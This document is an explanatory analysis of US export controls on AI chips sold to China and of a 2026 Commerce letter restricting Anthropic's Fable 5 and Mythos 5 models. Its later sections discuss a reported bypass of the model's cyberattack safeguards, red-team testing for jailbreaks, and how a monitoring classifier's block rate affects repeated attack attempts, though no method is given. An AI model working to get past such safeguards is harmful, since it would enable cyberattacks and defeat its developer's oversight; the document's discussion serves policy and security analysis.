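The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the worldwide license requirement, and with it the national limits. It also deleted 4E091, the Commerce Control List's only entry for model weights, five months after it had restricted an Anthropic model by letter. Chip sellers saw little change at first because since May 2025 they had been trading as if the rule no longer applied.

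According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survived. One is a license exception for manufacturing, which lets private companies outside Group D:5 and Macau receive controlled chips to develop, build or store products that contain them. Without it, server makers might need licenses for parts that only pass through their factories. The other is the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. If a company makes an advanced AI chip abroad with US technology, the EAR apply to it wherever it is going, even if no license is needed for that country. BIS can then require a license for another country by naming it, and in the same rule it named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

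## Licensing Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips for China

While BIS was declining to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also changed which chips Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. Nine months later it created a way for Nvidia to sell the H200 there, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP.

### The H20 letter and its reversal

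On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a license to send the H20 to China or any other country in Group D:5. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. The government said it was worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The H20 had needed no license under the 2023 rule. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under one of the rule's lower cut-offs, 2,400. But TPP counts only arithmetic, and Nvidia had given the H20 very fast memory. Fast memory matters most when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read the model's weights for every token it writes. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes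 a second, so it can read the whole model

4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57

times a second. The H100, at 3,350 gigabytes a second, manages 48. A single user could therefore get answers faster from the H20, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. (The H100 does better with many users at once, since one reading of the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.) As with the A800, BIS had limited one quantity and Nvidia had kept another.

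The government changed its position within about three months, although the chips were no less capable than they had been in April. In July it told AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, that license applications for a similar chip, the MI308, would "move forward for review", and it gave Nvidia a similar signal about the H20. According to Notebookcheck's *Washington clears AMD to resume shipments of advanced AI chips to China*, Nvidia had expected the restrictions to cost it about $5.5 billion and AMD about $800 million.

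In August President Trump announced that the two companies would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, and BIS began granting licenses. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected "15% or more" but had published no regulation requiring it. Little money was at stake because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million.

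### The H200 and the limits in the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. ArcaMax quotes him as writing on social media that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision with a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), that took effect on January 15. Exporters still needed a license, but BIS would now consider some applications case by case instead of presuming it should deny them.

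To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS did not publish scores for individual chips, but anyone can work them out from the manufacturers' specifications:

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
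| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. It is about a quarter below both limits, while AMD's MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS gave both chips as examples, so it probably chose that limit to include the MI325X. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is well above both limits.

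In its summary, BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip just below the limits. The regulation's text doesn't repeat that restriction, but a cap on volume has some of the same effect.

### Who checks the conditions?

An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify that it meets a list of conditions. BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" using whatever methods it thought appropriate, and the departments that review license applications see the same evidence. Certifying the various conditions requires very different kinds of knowledge.

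The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any US order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for US users. To check this, BIS would have to know Nvidia's order book and the production schedule of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and judge what TSMC would have made instead. That judgment is hard even for an expert, since the H200 and the Blackwell chips use versions of the same manufacturing process. The rule requires no outside auditor, so BIS depends on the seller's data unless it investigates for itself.

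The volume condition limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the amount, measured in TPP, that US customers have received since it went on sale. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s in the United States, it may export 500,000. A chip with no US sales has an allowance of zero, so a new chip designed for China could not be exported unless it also sold in the United States. This condition is the easiest to verify because BIS needs only sales records. But the count includes every chip delivered since launch, so an older model can have a large allowance even after US buyers have moved on to a better one.

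The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, and the exporter passes this information on to BIS. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses and list any remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. BIS has long experience checking buyers, but its officers can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Remote use is even harder to check, because counting the chips in a building does not show who logs in to them.

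If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would seem to stop Alibaba, which runs a cloud business, from publishing an open-weight model trained on its H200s. BIS may not have meant that, and it is hard to see how Nvidia could promise that Alibaba would comply.

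Before each shipment, a laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and built-in memory. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. This is the only condition that requires an independent technical check, which suits chips because their specifications can be measured. Testing would catch an exporter who shipped Blackwell chips labeled as H200s, if the laboratory tested enough of them.

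BIS lets the laboratory test a sample and sets no minimum size. Suppose that 1% of a large shipment consists of more powerful chips. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or 39%

With a sample of 300, it rises to 95%. BIS's rule also doesn't require testing laboratories to be accredited, even though the Commerce Department already had a way to establish their competence through NIST's national accreditation program. Instead, BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

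According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), the bureau announced that the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security". However, the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only their performance.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That estimate seems low, given that the form asks about the world's chip factories. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters of "certification risk". Exporters have to vouch for facts that only their customers or suppliers know.

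### What BIS approved

Export license applications are normally confidential, but ECRA lets the leaders of the responsible congressional committees obtain them. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the act to publish application and approval figures on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists requests to sell 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000.

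BIS approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which cites a BIS summary dated May 11. Even if all of them were H200s, the less powerful of the two, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, nearly 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let BIS license to Poland over three years. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. Nvidia had applied to sell 445,000 to Tencent alone.

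The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications. Commerce replied that its January rule had imposed significant additional security requirements.

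BIS's January rule bars "military end users" as the EAR define them, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting that definition. Some buyers also joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Still, approving such large sales to companies that another department links to China's military needs an explanation, which the published figures don't provide. The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* identifies another surprising buyer, ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran.

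Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals while applications for other goods faced long delays. Mast's committee has raised concerns that some intermediaries named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smuggling.

### What China let in

A US license did not guarantee delivery to a Chinese company. In January 2026, China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May, BIS had cleared about ten buyers, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that none had received a chip and that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. Lutnick attributed this to Beijing's desire to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including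 ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China then began to admit some chips under its own case-by-case licenses. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first deliveries, but that each had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. Many of the chips kept outside went to Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes as unable to power them.

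By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 on the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considered the stored chips to be in China already.

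Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. This is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, it would have received at most $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion pays for about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

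On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Six days later, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, as chief executive.

### Is the payment an illegal export tax?

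The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." ECRA also forbids the government to charge a fee for handling an export license application. The 15% payment on the H20 was open to challenge under both provisions because it was a share of export revenue that companies had agreed to pay while the government was deciding on their licenses. In August 2025 the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

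For the H200, the government collected the 25% in a form that is easier to defend, as an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, pays the tariff, has them tested and sends them on to China. The tariff would have raised about $600 million if the government had assessed it on the full $2.4 billion in sales.

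Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, told Lutnick on November 12 that this was still an unconstitutional export tax, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*. They opened an investigation and told the administration to preserve its records.

The government can answer that Nvidia owes the tariff when a chip enters the country, no matter where the chip goes next, and that Congress gave the president broad power over imports. It can also argue that the chips come to the United States for a real purpose, which is security testing.

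But the details of the scheme favor Wyden and Neal. BIS reviews applications case by case only for chips exported "from the United States" and still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, so Nvidia can't avoid the tariff by shipping directly. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), and JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* notes broad exemptions for US data centers and start-ups. Chips bound for China are therefore the obvious source of revenue. Trump had also announced the 25% as part of the decision to allow the sales. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a charge on exporters that the government had called a user fee, because it worked like a tax. A court that took the same approach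 here might well disregard the label "tariff".

A court might never rule on the tariff. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue because it pays the tariff, but it also needs BIS to approve its next license, which may discourage it from suing.

### Do the sales create dependence or speed up Chinese AI?

Kessler defended the sales in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes switching expensive. Every sale also takes a customer from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and pays for research at Nvidia. Huang told a podcaster in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's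 exit* (2026).

Chinese companies want the chips. Chinese alternatives do not yet match the H200, especially when it runs Nvidia's software, and by late October an eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules.

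But the dependence argument works only if the Chinese government lets its companies depend on American chips, and it has not. Chinese officials reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s for training and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running models. If that plan works, China will get American chips for training, where its own are weakest, while its chipmakers keep a large protected market. Before the January rule, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser and a supporter of the sales, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

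Opponents argue that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. Mast warned in January that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, the party would probably overtake the United States in AI. A week later, his committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill requiring licenses for such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that chip controls had strengthened America's advantage. Their statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), includes no evidence that outsiders can check.

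The size of the effect depends on how many chips arrive. With H200s running at 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take:

| Chips | What the number represents | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | What several Chinese companies have each obtained | 292 |
| 150,000 | BIS approvals for Tencent | 19 |
| 879,868 | All BIS approvals, as if in one cluster | 3 |

The last row is unrealistic, because the buyers are competitors and wouldn't pool their chips. The Tencent row is more worrying. A company that could train a model of that size in three weeks could try several approaches in the time it would take to try one with 10,000 chips. The opponents therefore have a strong case against what BIS approved, but a much weaker one against what the mainland has received so far.

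Nobody can yet measure the H200's effect on Chinese AI. CAISI's comparisons could be used to look for it, but the latest Chinese model it has publicly assessed, Kimi K3, came out in July, when Kessler was still describing exports as minimal. Lutnick agreed on December 2 to testify publicly about the chip sales before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

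## The June 2026 letter to Anthropic: an export control on a released model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, like those Nvidia had received about its chips. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting foreign nationals use an AI model that was already on the market. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

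### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the model on June 9 in two versions with different safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license for every export, reexport or transfer of either version, including deemed exports to foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties for not complying, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

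The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not US citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it disabled both versions worldwide that night. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them.

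That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* put the number of signatures above 120. Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day.

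On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again without a license. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under export control.

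Commerce lifted the license requirement for both versions on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No US law requires a developer to get such approval. Lutnick ended the control by dropping the requirement, first for named users and then for everyone, rather than by granting licenses, which the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have reviewed.

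### Two accounts of June 12

Commerce acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was and what happened before the letter.

The administration describes the letter as a last resort. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He compared the danger to that of a working "cyber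 weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, called the order a misunderstanding. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a finding like this one, nobody could release new models. It later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

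If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, since a Chinese intelligence service could have used the Chinese model. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone would extend the method to harder tasks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic responds that the bypass did not give access to those abilities.

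It is also unclear how much time Anthropic had to respond. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first contacted Anthropic on the Friday the letter was sent. If so, the request to pause and the order came on the same day, and a refusal looks less stubborn than Sacks made it sound.

The government gave several reasons for the control, which required different remedies. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic could improve. But the official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the model. This last reason best explains why Commerce restored Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards. Commerce could list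 the users of Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Some observers suspected that the letter was retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models. The suspicion is understandable, especially since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, but later events fit it less well. Commerce settled the matter in under three weeks, and within two weeks of the letter the government had also asked OpenAI to limit a release.

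### The two legal grounds

The first legal ground in Lutnick's letter was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). That section lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The provision expressly allows Commerce to impose an interim control by informing one person that a license is required, so Commerce could use a letter. But the control applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which includes a period for public comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Commerce could argue that an "interim"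 control is useful only if it can come before a slow process ends. But the provision refers to technology already identified, and the letter came three days after Fable 5's release.

The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires no such process. It lets BIS tell a company it needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the law firm found no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

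If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the export control would have stopped millions of harmless users, such as Canadian programmers, and delayed a competent spy only slightly. The best defense of the letter's breadth is that a Chinese military intelligence officer could easily open an account from Canada without Anthropic knowing. But the same officer could also use an American's account, which the letter did not restrict.

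Commerce normally uses is-informed letters more narrowly, for sales to particular customers, and often follows them with a public rule, as it did six weeks after its August 2022 letter to Nvidia. For the AI models, Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, which BIS could use once it had decided which technical features make a model dangerous. Every developer could then see which models were controlled. Choosing those features would have been the hard part, and CAISI does this kind of work.

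### Is access to a model an export?

Both legal grounds apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. Suppose the Canadian programmer asks Fable 5 a question from Toronto. Her prompt travels to a data center, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. She never receives the model weights, so Anthropic has not sent her the model in any ordinary sense.

BIS had considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about users' nationality, whereas in 2026 Commerce expected Anthropic to sort its users by nationality at once.

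The 2009 opinion has exceptions. A provider that sends its customers controlled software or technical manuals is exporting them. A provider also needs a license if it knows its service will help someone make missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS therefore had some power over online services, but that power depended on what the provider knew about a particular customer.

The January 2011 opinion dealt with foreign IT staff at a cloud company who might see controlled technology that customers had stored there. According to a passage quoted on Export Law Blog, BIS decided that the company was not the exporter of its customers' data and so could not be making a deemed export. The opinion offers Anthropic little protection when its own foreign engineers work on model weights, because the weights belong to Anthropic.

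The third opinion comes closest to the Toronto case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns customers who run a vendor's programs on a server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government, and therefore no basis for requiring a license. DeButts (2014) wrote that companies now had a complete account of how they could sell online software abroad without export authorization. Businesses widely relied on the three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

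But the 2014 opinion also says that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. This gap matters for Fable 5 because the model can give users knowledge they never had, whereas an online spreadsheet gives them back their own data in a new form. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's answers could fit this definition, for example if they enabled a cyberattack. If Fable 5 wrote such an answer for the programmer in Toronto, the answer itself would cross the border.

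This is the government's best argument for controlling what users receive, but it doesn't support the letter as Lutnick wrote it. The letter restricted the two models rather than particular answers, so it also covered help with recipes and tax forms. According to Mayer Brown, the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. A blanket ban would make more sense if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block dangerous answers, and whether they could was a technical question.

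The rules are different inside the United States, where a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that if access counts as a release, an export can happen while both the model and the user are in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that interpretation a considerable stretch. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 sees none of its weights, architecture or source code.

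Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by "distillation", which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay addresses this with a comparison to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The comparison works for foreign nationals in the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an ordinary export of software.

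The letter's restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees had the firmest legal basis but did the least for security. A foreign engineer who handles the model's weights has access to the technology, so requiring a license for that engineer is a fairly conventional deemed export control. But Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick lifted the restriction for Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26.

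BIS had also taken a narrower view of AI models seventeen months earlier. Its AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of the largest closed models but required no license to use them through an app or a programming interface. The Government Accountability Office confirmed a month before the letter that the rule was still legally in effect. Harvard Law Review treats it as already rescinded, which would have left BIS with no listed control on weights. Commerce was declining to enforce the rule when it used the letter to claim a much wider power over access.

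### The bill in Congress

While Commerce was claiming this power, Congress was considering a bill that would grant it. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* showed it in the Senate Banking Committee that summer.

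Mike Lawler, who sponsored the *Remote Access Security Act*, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" and called this a major loophole (Congressional Record, 2026). If he was right, Commerce lacked the power it used in its June letter to Anthropic.

Commerce could make two arguments, though neither helps it much. The first is that Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that already exists. Gabe Amo, who spoke for the bill on the Democratic side, said only that current law doesn't "explicitly" cover remote access. The second is that the debate was mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips, although one member mentioned foreign access to tools for offensive cyber operations. But the bill's wording is general, and an agency seldom benefits from a sponsor's statement that its rules don't cover something.

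The bill would settle much of the dispute over users in Toronto. It would also cover foreign nationals in the United States who use a model on a server elsewhere, whether or not they had received a "release". But it would require Commerce to tell the responsible committees about planned regulations, including the risk, the method and the economic effects. Lutnick's letter was private, and the public learned its text from the press.

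### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. The court could have decided whether Commerce had the power to send the letter. Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential."

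Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. The complaint claimed that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from regulating under emergency economic powers. The letter relied on ECRA instead, but section 1754(b) of ECRA bars Commerce from using the act to control items that the president cannot regulate under those emergency powers. Legion would still have had to show that a model and its answers count as informational materials.

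Legion also had to overcome ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers the sections under which courts usually review agency decisions. It could not simply argue that Commerce had acted hastily or explained itself badly. It had a better chance arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute, and the advisory opinions and Lawler's speech would have been useful evidence.

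Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains, so the court never ruled. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A control that lasts 18 days can do serious damage to a small company and still end before a court reaches the main question. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, was not a party to the suit and was negotiating with the department it would have had to sue.

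### Who assessed the risk, and when

For several weeks before Fable 5's release, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations to test the model's safeguards. The testers spent thousands of hours in total. According to the company, nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had then approved the release.

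It is much less clear who assessed Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter. At a July 14 hearing on BIS's budget, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his bureau's mission was to safeguard critical technology and supply chains (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Members also asked him how the government had judged the danger of Anthropic's model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the Commerce Department handles assessment, and he named CAISI.

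Kessler identified the office responsible for assessing models but did not make clear whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before June 12. "Our evaluation" may have meant the tests before the release, but those had not led the government to stop the release. Critics saw no sign that CAISI's experts had taken part in the decision. The four House members had asked Lutnick on June 18 to explain the technical evaluations behind the letter and say who prepared them.

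The think tank CEPA says the model went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. That left little time for a full evaluation, but probably enough for a useful first check. By the night of June 12, Anthropic had compared the report's results with what GPT-5.5 could do. CAISI had tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it worked for Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who signed the letter. He could have asked it for the same comparison, but no rule required him to.

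Other departments had no guaranteed say either. Kessler told the committee that the letter did not go through an interagency review and did not need one. When BIS issues such letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments would therefore have had a formal say in a license application from Anthropic to serve one Canadian customer, but they had none in Commerce's decision to cut off all its Canadian customers.

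CAISI's role after the letter is easier to establish. Anthropic reported on June 30 that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own summary of a judgment in its favor. If the summary is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, which is awkward for the department. Commerce could still argue that strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

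### The improved safeguards

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. When it blocks something, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a bypass that gets only slightly past the classifier would reach only those requests.

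Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It does not say who measured this or how many attempts they made. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, and the difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of getting through each time, and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

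At a block rate of 99.9%, it is about 10%. Real attackers would succeed less often, because repeated attempts leave a record. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days partly to catch these attackers, and it says what does get through may not be detailed enough to be useful. The figure also covers only the one method that Amazon reported, not methods that nobody has found yet.

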